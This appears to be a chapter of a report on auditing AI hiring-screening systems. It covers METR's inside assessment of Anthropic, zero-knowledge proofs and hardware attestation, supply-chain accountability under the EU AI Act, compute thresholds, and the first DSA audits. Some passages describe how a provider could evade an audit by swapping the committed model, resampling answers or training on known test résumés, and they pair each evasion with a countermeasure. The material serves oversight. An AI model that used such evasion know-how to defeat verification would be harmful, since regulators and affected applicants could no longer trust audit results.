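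Regulators may come to need these tools anyway because, as Lindsey notes, newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output may reveal less about how they reached an answer. For now, an auditor could reasonably use activations to suggest explanations for a gap, but should confirm each one by changing the inputs or the activations and measuring the effect on decisions.

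### An assessment from inside a company

METR's study of Anthropic, which concerned the speed of AI research rather than fairness, is a good example of what an outside evaluator can learn from documents, data and staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time workers spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use models for free.

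METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, this ratio fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Even with unusually good access, METR could not settle how large the acceleration was.

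Access revealed a difference between what Anthropic published and what it wrote privately, which nobody could have found from the public report alone. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August Anthropic publicly said AI had significantly sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models was low but says Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

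The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

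These terms are better than undisclosed deletions, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. A regulator doesn't have to accept the same terms if the law lets it read the full version. It could then publish a redacted report and keep the evidence available for an appeal.

### Security, secrecy and cost

Providers object that inside access could leak weights or trade secrets, and this risk exists even if the auditor is honest. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

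Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can study the weights without taking a copy. The auditor could develop tests on a mock model, and the provider could then run them on the real model on its own servers. The interface needs careful design, because seemingly harmless outputs can reveal weights. For example, if an auditor sees that multiplying an activation of 0.5 by a weight gives 0.15, the weight must be 0.3.

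Auditors can get more flexible access by working at the provider's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. They also point to the contracts and conflict-of-interest laws that bind financial auditors. They argue that with such safeguards, an auditor may be less of a risk than an employee, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

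The objection about staff time is harder to answer. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks to study one question at one company. At the same rate, examining the screening model's provider and its three hosts would take about 110 person-weeks. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues for starting with queries, which work on any kind of model and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. It also argues that the answers are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but that is true only if the provider treats the auditor like everyone else.

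A regulator could sensibly measure the gap with queries first, then request specific records or tests to explain it. Some of its questions may not require the auditor to see the provider's secrets.

### Proving a result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof can convince the auditor that a hidden model produced a particular result. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, usually a hash, which is a short code calculated from all of them. Nobody can feasibly find a different set of weights with the same hash. The provider then runs the committed model and proves that it did the calculation correctly.

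The proof system has to turn the calculation into equations that it can check. It can't divide directly, for example. To prove that 17 divided by 5 is 3, ignoring the remainder, the provider supplies the answer 3 and the remainder 2, and the system checks that

$$17 = 3 \times 5 + 2, \qquad 0 \le 2 < 5$$

A neural network requires a huge number of such equations. The provider encodes them as polynomials that match only if every equation holds. Two different polynomials of degree at most $D$ agree at no more than $D$ points, so if the verifier compares them at a random point from $q$ possible values, the chance of missing an error is at most $D/q$. With $D = 2^{30}$ and $q = 2^{254}$, this bound is $2^{-224}$, which is effectively zero. The verifier therefore doesn't have to repeat the calculation, and additional steps keep the weights hidden.

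Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, extended this from a model's answers to its training. Their protocol, ZkAudit, would work like this for a small screening model:

1. The provider publishes commitments to its training examples. A public source of random numbers fixes the order in which training uses them, so the provider can't choose an order that produces a result it wants.
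2. The provider trains the model and proves each step. It then publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
3. The auditor sends a function $F$ of the data and weights. $F$ might run the model on 2,000 résumés and return only the gap between men and women.
4. The provider calculates $F$ and returns the result with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

The auditor learns that the gap is 5 points but doesn't see the weights, the training data or, in this version, the 2,000 decisions. The two sides still have to agree on $F$, since a function that returned the whole training set would reveal the data the proof is meant to hide. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against an attacker who plants harmful examples in the data before the provider commits to it.

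The same idea can produce a fairness certificate, a proof that a model met a fairness condition. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes Confidential-PROFITT, a 2022 method for proving that a provider trained a decision tree under fairness constraints. The method keeps the tree and its training data secret. Decision trees are far simpler than language models, so this certificate wouldn't be available for the model in the running example.

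### What proofs cost

Proofs that an answer came from a particular language model have recently become much more practical. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) described them as computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that it generated proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, at 110 tokens per second on one H100 processor. Generating the proofs costs 70 to 95 times as much as running the model normally, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

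The table compares this with ZkAudit's costs from 2024:

| Model | What the provider proves | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small film recommender | One training step on one example | 3 to 24 seconds |
| Small film recommender | An item's rank, to within 5 or 1 percentage points | $0.42 or $10.59 |
| Small film recommender | The effect of changing its training, by training it twice | $8,456 |
| MobileNet v2, an image model with about 3.5 million weights | One training step on one image | 48 to 328 seconds |
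| Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | A language model's answer | 110 tokens per second |

Checking a ZkAudit proof takes about 10 milliseconds, so the provider does nearly all the computation. The time for each training step varies with the precision of the arithmetic. With enough precision, three image models lost only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points of accuracy compared with ordinary training.

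The costs of ZkAudit's rank check show that a proof doesn't reduce the number of samples an audit needs. Estimating an item's rank to within 5 points took 600 samples, while estimating it to within 1 point took 14,979, which is 25 times as many and cost 25 times as much. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also priced a check for demographic disparity at $108, but they ran it on 1,020 photographs of flowers, so the test doesn't show how well the check would find discrimination.

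They also compare the $8,456 audit with the $13 million average cost of a financial audit for a large US company. This makes the method look cheaper than it would be for larger models, because the film recommender is tiny and costs rise with model size. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes training as substantially harder to prove than answering, since it takes much longer and each step depends on the previous ones. A regulator can therefore ask for proofs of the screening model's answers, but not yet for a proof of how the provider trained it.

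Proving answers may be practical for hiring. If each résumé, job description and answer together come to 1,000 tokens, and FlashProve's rate applies to tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, proving all the answers in a 2,000-résumé audit would take about five hours on one processor. A million applications would take about 105 days. That is manageable for decisions that affect people's jobs, but few chatbot companies would accept a 70-fold increase in their computing costs.

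A regulator could also demand proofs for a random sample of past decisions. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends sampling when a system produces answers too quickly to prove them all. The host would have to commit to every input and answer at the time, before knowing which ones the regulator will pick. If the host used a different model for 5% of answers, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it did so for only 1%, the regulator would need 299 proofs for the same chance. A statistical identity test has the same chance of sampling a swapped answer, but with proofs the auditor can also recognise it, because the host can't prove that the committed model produced it.

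The commitment must cover the random numbers that determine a language model's choice of words. If the model advances a particular résumé 30% of the time, a provider that runs it three times and keeps the best answer has a 66% chance of advancing that résumé. Every attempt comes from the right model, so a proof that did not fix the random numbers would be valid for whichever answer the provider kept. The auditor can prevent this by supplying the random numbers after the provider commits to the weights.

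### Secure hardware

Attestation takes less computation because a chip runs the model normally and then signs a statement about what it ran. The chip keeps the program in a protected area that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. It calculates a hash of the program and signs it with a secret key. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, then compares the hash with that of the approved program.

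For an audit, that program would load the committed model, run the test résumés and report the gap. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes earlier work on attestable audits that uses this approach for safety benchmarks. An outsider can confirm which model was tested, under what conditions, and that nobody altered the results, without having to trust the organisation that ran the audit or its computers.

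The outside auditor does have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which could certify a false key or make a chip that leaks its secrets. The host has the chip in its own building and may have the time and motive to attack it. If the host in India extracted the signing key, it could attest that it was running the approved program while running something else. With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor doesn't have to trust the hardware but still relies on the underlying cryptography and on software that checks the proof correctly.

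*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* recommends zero-knowledge proofs when an auditor wants to trust only cryptography and keep evidence that others can check later. It recommends secure hardware when everyone trusts the manufacturer. The screening model's hosts could use hardware attestation for its answers every day and also supply proofs for a random sample of them. The sample could expose a host that had broken its chip's protection, and the regulator wouldn't have to pay for millions of proofs.

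### Choosing what to prove

An audit can miss a disparity even when the provider's proof is valid. The model in the earlier example advances 30% of men and 30% of women but only 15% of women aged 50 and over. If the auditor asks only for the gap between men and women, the provider can prove that it is zero. If the provider knows the test résumés in advance, it can also train the model to handle them well and then prove the gap on those résumés. The auditor should therefore choose the résumés after the provider commits to the weights, and keep them secret until then.

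A proof of fairness depends on the data as much as on the model. Suppose a provider proves that its model has no gap between men and women on its German training data. The model advances 40% of applicants with local experience and 10% of those without it. In the German data, half of the men and half of the women have local experience, so both groups advance at 25%. Among Indian applicants, 60% of men and 30% of women have it, so the model advances 28% of the men and 19% of the women. The proof is still valid for the German data, but the gap in India is 9 percentage points.

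A proof or attestation from an audit doesn't show that employers use the audited model. A provider could commit to a fair model, prove that it passed, and serve customers a different one. To prevent this, each of the three endpoints has to supply proofs or attestations that its live answers come from the model committed to in the audit, and somebody has to check this evidence. The evidence must also cover the whole input, including any system prompt the host adds. It doesn't cover what happens after the model answers, so the proofs remain valid even if an employer's own software rejects some of the applicants the model advanced.

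## Tracing who trained, supplied and operates the system

Even if the host in Germany can prove that it ran the audited model, the regulator still has to decide which company should be held responsible for a rejection. Suppose a woman in Munich applies for a job and is rejected. Five companies contributed to that decision. The employer used a vendor's recruiting software, the software sent her résumé to the host, and the host ran the screening model. The provider made that model by fine-tuning (further training) another developer's base model.

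In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call a group of companies linked by flows of data an "algorithmic supply chain". They argue that usually no single company controls the whole chain, and that holding the wrong one to account defeats the purpose.

### Following one rejection back

The regulator can start with the employer, which may be the only company the applicant knows about, and work back one step at a time. A typical division of control and records would be:

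| Company | What it controls | Records it holds | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Job description, cut-offs, human review of rejections | Applications and outcomes | Other companies' prompts, model version, training data |
| Software vendor | How the software reads résumés, its own prompt, choice of host | Requests sent and answers received | Weights, the host's settings |
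| Host | Hardware, precision, routing | Request logs, model files, bills | The employer's final decision, how anyone trained the model |
| Provider (fine-tuner) | Fine-tuning data, new versions | Fine-tuning data, version history, test results | Live requests, the base model's training data |
| Base-model developer | Original training, licence terms | Training and computing records | Whether anyone uses the model for hiring |

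Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see of its supply chain, and note that a company may know little about others only one or two steps away. Contracts can help a company see further, for example by giving the vendor a right to the host's logs.

The path may also differ between applicants, because the vendor's software might switch to a second host when the first is busy. The regulator therefore needs the record of the applicant's own request, not just a diagram of the chain. This record is easy to find if every company stores the same identifier with the request. Otherwise, the regulator has to match times. If the host answers 20 requests a second and its clock could be up to two seconds ahead of or behind the vendor's, about 80 requests could be the applicant's.

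One large cloud company may appear at several points in the chain. It might rent computers to the base-model developer, run the host's servers and store the vendor's files. Cobbe and colleagues see this as a concentration of power in a few companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. This overlap could also help a regulator, since one demand for records might cover several steps.

A regulator can use public information to decide where to look first. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 developers of large models and searched for news articles, press releases and company blogs that mentioned them. They used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 documents. Their map covers about 9,700 organisations and shows who supplies, funds or owns whom. It is most complete around the large developers and leaves out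 private deals. The Munich employer and a small vendor would probably not be on it, so the regulator would need their contracts.

### When no single company caused the gap

Records show which companies took part, but not how much each contributed to an unfair result. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why users of a system may not learn of a risk. A supplier may keep what it knows about the risk confidential, it may not realise that it has created one, or the risk may arise only when several companies' technologies interact.

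An auditor can look for such interactions by changing one part of the system at a time. Suppose the auditor sends the same résumés through four set-ups and measures the gap between men and women:

| | Without the vendor's prompt | With the vendor's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 point | 1 point |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 points | 5 points |

Fine-tuning adds 2 points by itself. The prompt adds another 2, but only on the fine-tuned model. Perhaps the prompt asks for uninterrupted experience, and the fine-tuning data taught the model to count parental leave as an interruption. With a tolerance of 3 points, the provider's model would pass a test without the prompt. If the vendor tried the prompt only on the base model, it would find no problem.

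*Position is Power* (2025), a study of system prompts, asks whether a company should be responsible only for its own prompt or also for how that prompt interacts with the others. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests allocating responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. By those criteria, the vendor should probably be responsible for not testing the combination, because it chose the prompt and could send test résumés through the finished product. The provider would share responsibility if it knew how its model treated parental leave and didn't warn the vendor.

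European data protection law already allows for shared responsibility. It places most duties on data controllers, the organisations that determine why and how to process personal data. Cobbe and colleagues describe rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice found that one chain had several controllers. A company can be a controller without having access to the data, but it isn't usually responsible for steps it doesn't influence. So the employer can't escape responsibility for screening just because the records are on the host's servers.

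### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties by role. Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. This is narrower than the term's meaning in an audit. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system in its work. In the running example, the provider is the company that sells the screening model, and the deployer is the employer.

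The Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, regardless of the model's size. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, check the training data for bias, design the system to log events automatically and keep technical documentation for ten years. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system and tell applicants that it is being used. Each must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, so logs requested after that may no longer exist.

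The Act also gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that significantly affects them. The Munich employer would have to explain the model's role in the rejection, but it depends on the vendor and the provider for much of the answer because they know more about the model.

Another company can take over the provider's duties in three ways:

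- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, though a contract can divide the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, meaning a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The vendor would become the provider if it sold the screening model under its own brand. An employer that told a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants might also become the provider. When the provider's duties move, the original provider normally has to cooperate and give the new one the information it needs.

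Hosts are harder to classify because the Act has no separate category for a company that only runs someone else's model. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with companies that supply its components and services, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A hosting contract seems to qualify. A host that replaced the model with another could arguably be making a substantial modification, but a regulator would first have to show that the model had been replaced.

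The base-model developer has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. It must document the model, give companies that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits, and publish a summary of its training data. The developer can meet these duties without knowing that a customer uses the model for hiring.

The Act also covers providers outside the EU if people use their systems' output inside it. A non-EU provider of a high-risk system must appoint a representative in the EU, so the German regulator should have somebody to contact even if the provider has no office in Germany. The regulator's powers determine whether it can enforce an order.

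### Training at several sites

The trail doesn't always lead from the base model to a single data centre. In the method called data parallelism, several copies of a model train at the same time on different parts of the data. From time to time they combine what they have learned. In the simplest version, $K$ copies start from the same weights $w$, train separately until copy $k$ has weights $w_k$, and then all continue from the average:

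$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k - w)$$

Suppose three data centres each train a copy of a model, and one weight starts a round at 0.30 and ends it at 0.32, 0.35 and 0.29. All three copies continue from the average, 0.32. The same happens to every other weight in each round, so an auditor can't explain the finished model from one site's records. The auditor needs to know which data each site used and when the sites combined their updates.

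Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, explain that companies split training across data centres partly because one site may not be able to supply enough electricity. The largest training runs at the time drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households. OpenAI used several data centres to train GPT-4.5, and Google did the same for Gemini 1.5. Newer methods often need about 500 times less communication between copies of the model, so training can work over much slower connections.

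Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates the work across many sites, from decentralised training, in which many contributors supply computers without a central coordinator. People often confuse the two. By 2025 the start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research had trained models of about 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections, though these models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size.

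When training is distributed across several sites, the regulator can direct its questions to the coordinating company, which decides what each site does and can produce records for all of them. A data centre's owner can confirm dates and electricity use but may know nothing about the training data.

In decentralised training there may be no equivalent company. In a fully peer-to-peer network, the computers divide the work among themselves, check one another's contributions and carry on if some drop out. Kryś and colleagues found that no project was fully peer-to-peer by 2025. Current projects may still have a central server that combines the updates or an organisation that assigns the work, and a regulator can approach whoever runs either. It can also approach individual contributors, but each could account for only a small part of the training. For hiring, the practical approach is to start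 with whoever sells or hosts the screening model and the employer that uses it, because they have their own duties however the base model was trained.

### Data that stays with its holders

Sometimes the training data are dispersed as well. In federated learning, the coordinator sends the model to the organisations that hold the data. Each one trains it on its own records and returns only the changed weights, which the coordinator usually averages in proportion to the number of records:

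$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\, w_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of records holder $i$ has and $n$ is the total. If three employers fine-tuned the screening model this way with 8,000, 1,500 and 500 past applications, the first would have 80% of the influence. If that employer had favoured men, the model could well learn to do the same.

An auditor would struggle to find this out because nobody has the combined data to search for biased decisions, planted examples or the auditor's own test résumés. The coordinator never received the records, so it can't hand them over. Some systems also encrypt the updates so that the coordinator learns only their total and can't tell how each employer's update changed the model.

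The auditor can ask each employer to run the same check on its own records and return counts, as in the pooled audits described earlier, but an employer could invent the counts. A regulator with the right to inspect records could visit a random sample of employers to check the counts. Kryś and colleagues point out, though, that federated learning can give access to private data that its owners wouldn't otherwise share, without the data having to leave the country.

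### What a compute threshold covers

Some laws use the amount of computation in training to decide which models need extra scrutiny. A standard estimate for a language model is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more when training works out how to adjust it. For a base model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens,

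$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25} \text{ operations}$$

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, so this developer would have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at $10^{26}$. The model is well below that and would have to be trained on nearly 42 trillion tokens to reach it.

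The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. If such a model were trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate based on its active parameters would be $1.5 \times 10^{24}$, below both thresholds. A regulator therefore needs to know the number of active parameters. It also needs to know the computation used in later stages such as reinforcement learning, which the formula leaves out.

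Regulators can also use the formula to help identify which company is responsible after fine-tuning. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the screening company trains the base model on another billion tokens, it uses $2.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or 1/15,000 of the original computation. The screening company remains responsible for the hiring system, but the base developer keeps the duties for the general-purpose model.

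There is now doubt about how well these thresholds identify the most capable models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that relying only on the $10^{26}$ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of $10^{25}$ for large developers. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

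Others object to a lower threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the proposed threshold could burden smaller developers and was about 100 times below the compute used to train the leading models. That implies those models used about $10^{27}$ operations, which doesn't fit most of Anthropic's 2026 models. It could still be right for other companies' models, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that in Europe, some researchers have recommended raising the EU's threshold to $10^{26}$. After Kaplan's disclosure, that looks like a mistake unless the Commission uses its power to designate models below the threshold more often.

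California still has choices to make as it implements SB 53, including which companies the law should cover, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

A compute threshold is nearly irrelevant for hiring. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters that showed a 3.01-point gap between Black and White names took roughly $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train, assuming about 15 trillion tokens. The 70-billion-parameter model that showed almost no gap took about nine times as many. A regulator that examined only models above $10^{25}$ operations would have missed both.

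### Records of sites, cloud use and chips

Thresholds also depend on honest figures. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own reports of training computation, with no independent technical means of checking them. Kryś and colleagues warn that dispersed training can weaken compute thresholds. Regulators and researchers have several kinds of record to choose from, and Ansari rates how ready each one is:

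| Record | What it can show | Main gap | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of sites, with inspections | Where the chips are and how many | Takes a lot of staff, no continuous view | Inspections possible now |
| Cloud companies' bills and usage data | Chip type, hours, power, network use | Excludes developers' own data centres | Now |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who rented the chips | Doesn't show what they ran | Near-term |
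| Registry of chips | Who owns each chip | Doesn't show what it computed | Near-term |
| Location checks by chips | Roughly where a chip is | Needs protection against tampering | Near-term in software |
| Meters on chips | Number of operations | No working prototype | Needs research |

A site register would list every data centre used in training, with its operator, dates, chips and share of the data. The coordinating company could compile the register from its own records. Inspectors could then visit some of the sites and count the chips.

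Cloud bills provide a rough check on a developer's figure. An Nvidia H100 processor can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. Training the example model would then take

$$\frac{3.6 \times 10^{25}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3600} = 25 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

which is about 104 days on 10,000 chips. If the bills show 70 million chip-hours, the true figure could be about $10^{26}$, and the developer has something to explain. The check isn't precise, because at 30% or 50% efficiency the expected figure would be 33 or 20 million. Chip-hours also include failed runs and experiments.

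*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a stricter method called compute accounting. A data centre records what its chips did, and a verifier checks the records, partly by rerunning some of the work. The centre then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. A centre with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If the verifier can confirm 80% of them, the rest would still be enough for $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations. That rules out a hidden run of $10^{26}$ operations at this site, but ruling out one of $10^{25}$ would require confirming about 92%. backslashN (2026) argues in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that Kaplan's disclosure is bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying computation, because a cluster too small to attract monitoring may be enough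 to train a capable model.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make advanced chips. Location checks rely on the speed of light. A chip that answers a server in Frankfurt within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, so it isn't in India. A slow answer is much weaker evidence that a chip is far away, since a nearby chip can also respond slowly. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years. Meters that count a chip's operations are much further from deployment. Ansari cites estimates that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would be another 4 years before enough chips had them.

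Some developers have begun to publish figures voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its computing power and announces a plan to give outside evaluators access to internal data. Auditors can compare such figures with bills and site records, but a company can stop publishing them at any time.

Few of these records would help explain the rejection in Munich. They mainly show whether the base-model developer reported its training honestly.

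## How legally required audits have worked so far

Most of the methods described so far come from research. Two laws already require regular audits, and the published results show how many of these methods auditors use in practice. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms and search engines. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose candidates, which could include the screening model.

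### What the Digital Services Act requires

Under Article 37 of the DSA, each platform hires and pays its own auditor every year. The fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months and can't audit it for more than ten years in a row (Zornetta, 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*). The audit covers many duties, such as handling complaints, explaining recommendations and reducing systemic risks, as well as any voluntary codes the platform has signed.

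The platform must open its data, algorithmic systems, testing environments and premises to the auditor and make its staff available. In principle, this gives auditors far more access than most of the researchers in earlier sections had.

For each duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative makes the overall opinion negative. A conclusion requires "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of certainty. An auditor who can't reach that level has to explain why.

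The report goes to the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against these platforms, and the platform publishes a version without confidential details. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to report how it will respond. It can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and proposes another way to comply. The auditor therefore can't force a change, but the Commission can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

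### Why financial auditing fits recommender systems badly

Most auditors in the first round followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for auditing things other than past financial statements. Auditors using it inspect documents, watch staff carry out a process, interview managers, ask third parties for confirmation and repeat some procedures themselves. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, point out that these techniques check whether a control works at one moment. That is reasonable in accounting, because software that requires a second signature on large payments in March will probably still require one in June unless somebody changes it.

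A recommender system, which chooses what each user sees, changes much more often. The company retrains it on new data and runs experiments with it, and its recommendations change with each user's behaviour. An option to turn off personalisation may be easy to find but have little effect after two weeks of viewing. An auditor can detect this only by following accounts over time.

For example, EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, audited Facebook and described inspecting "a submission" through the form for reporting illegal content and confirming that Facebook sent a receipt. One check may be enough if the software treats every submission alike. But if the system's behaviour varies between users, a single success rules out only failure rates above 95%, by the same calculation as the 3/n rule.

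Documents and on-screen explanations can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who relied on these explanations would have missed the error.

### How auditors tested the same rules on four platforms

Solarova and colleagues compared the first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which total about 180 pages. For three rules that require some knowledge of how an algorithm behaves, they recorded what each auditor tested, what evidence it cited and what it concluded. EY audited the first three platforms, and KPMG, another of the big accounting firms, audited TikTok.

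| Rule | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how recommendations work | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Couldn't get enough evidence about changes over the whole period |
| No ads based on profiling for users known to be minors | Reported validating the age classification, but gave no accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users stated; Meta showed minors no ads | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, leaving age checks unexamined |
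| No ad targeting based on profiling with sensitive data | Checked that advertisers couldn't select sensitive categories | Relied on contracts that made advertisers responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocked banned keywords |

Even the same firm used different tests for the same rule. Comparing YouTube's recommendations before and after a change gives some evidence of how the system behaves, but confirming that a button exists on Facebook does not. None of the three tests for sensitive data would detect an advertiser who reached people with a particular illness by targeting their other interests.

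Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok fared worse where its auditor admitted the limits of its evidence, while unsupported claims about other platforms led to positive conclusions. That would discourage auditors from admitting such limits, but four reports by two firms are too few to show a general pattern. The researchers saw only the public versions, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests.

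They recommend adding audits that use test accounts and can run for weeks. In their example, accounts posing as minors and adults use a platform for 20 days, and the auditor counts the ads that match each account's interests. If minors don't see significantly fewer such ads than adults, the auditor would conclude that the platform is profiling minors. This rule is unsound because a platform that profiled nobody would fail, and so might a compliant platform if the test had too few accounts to detect a real difference. It would be better to give the minors' accounts different interests and check whether they get different ads alongside the same videos.

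The researchers acknowledge other problems with test accounts, including artificial behaviour and results that are hard to replicate. They don't want to replace conventional audits, which can cover security, staffing and internal procedures that can't be examined through test accounts.

### What the first nineteen reports contained

Nineteen services published audits in late 2024, and three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, conducted 17 of them. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reviewed how all 19 treated systemic risks. Auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a response. They seldom judged whether the platform had found the right risks or whether its responses worked. In at least three audits, they recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not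 say whether any particular feature should have had one.

Many audit reports explicitly excluded the algorithms. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, by Holznagel, found that EY gave no opinion or assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithmic systems. EY explained that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may contain their programmers' biases. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contained similar statements. Holznagel argues convincingly that these risks are a reason to test the algorithms.

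The platforms also supplied many of the standards. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, so it often used Meta's own definitions. For example, the DSA requires recommendation settings to be "directly and easily accessible". *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) found that Pinterest took this to mean one click from the recommendations, Snapchat took it to mean available to all users, and TikTok redacted its definition. Two platforms could both get a positive opinion even if one would fail the other's test.

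But publishing these definitions was useful because outsiders can now dispute the numbers behind them. Holznagel learned from the Facebook audit that Meta counts 72 hours as a "timely" response to a complaint. The audit also showed that Facebook begins suspending users who "frequently" post plainly illegal content only after seven violations in a year, and then blocks them for just 24 hours.

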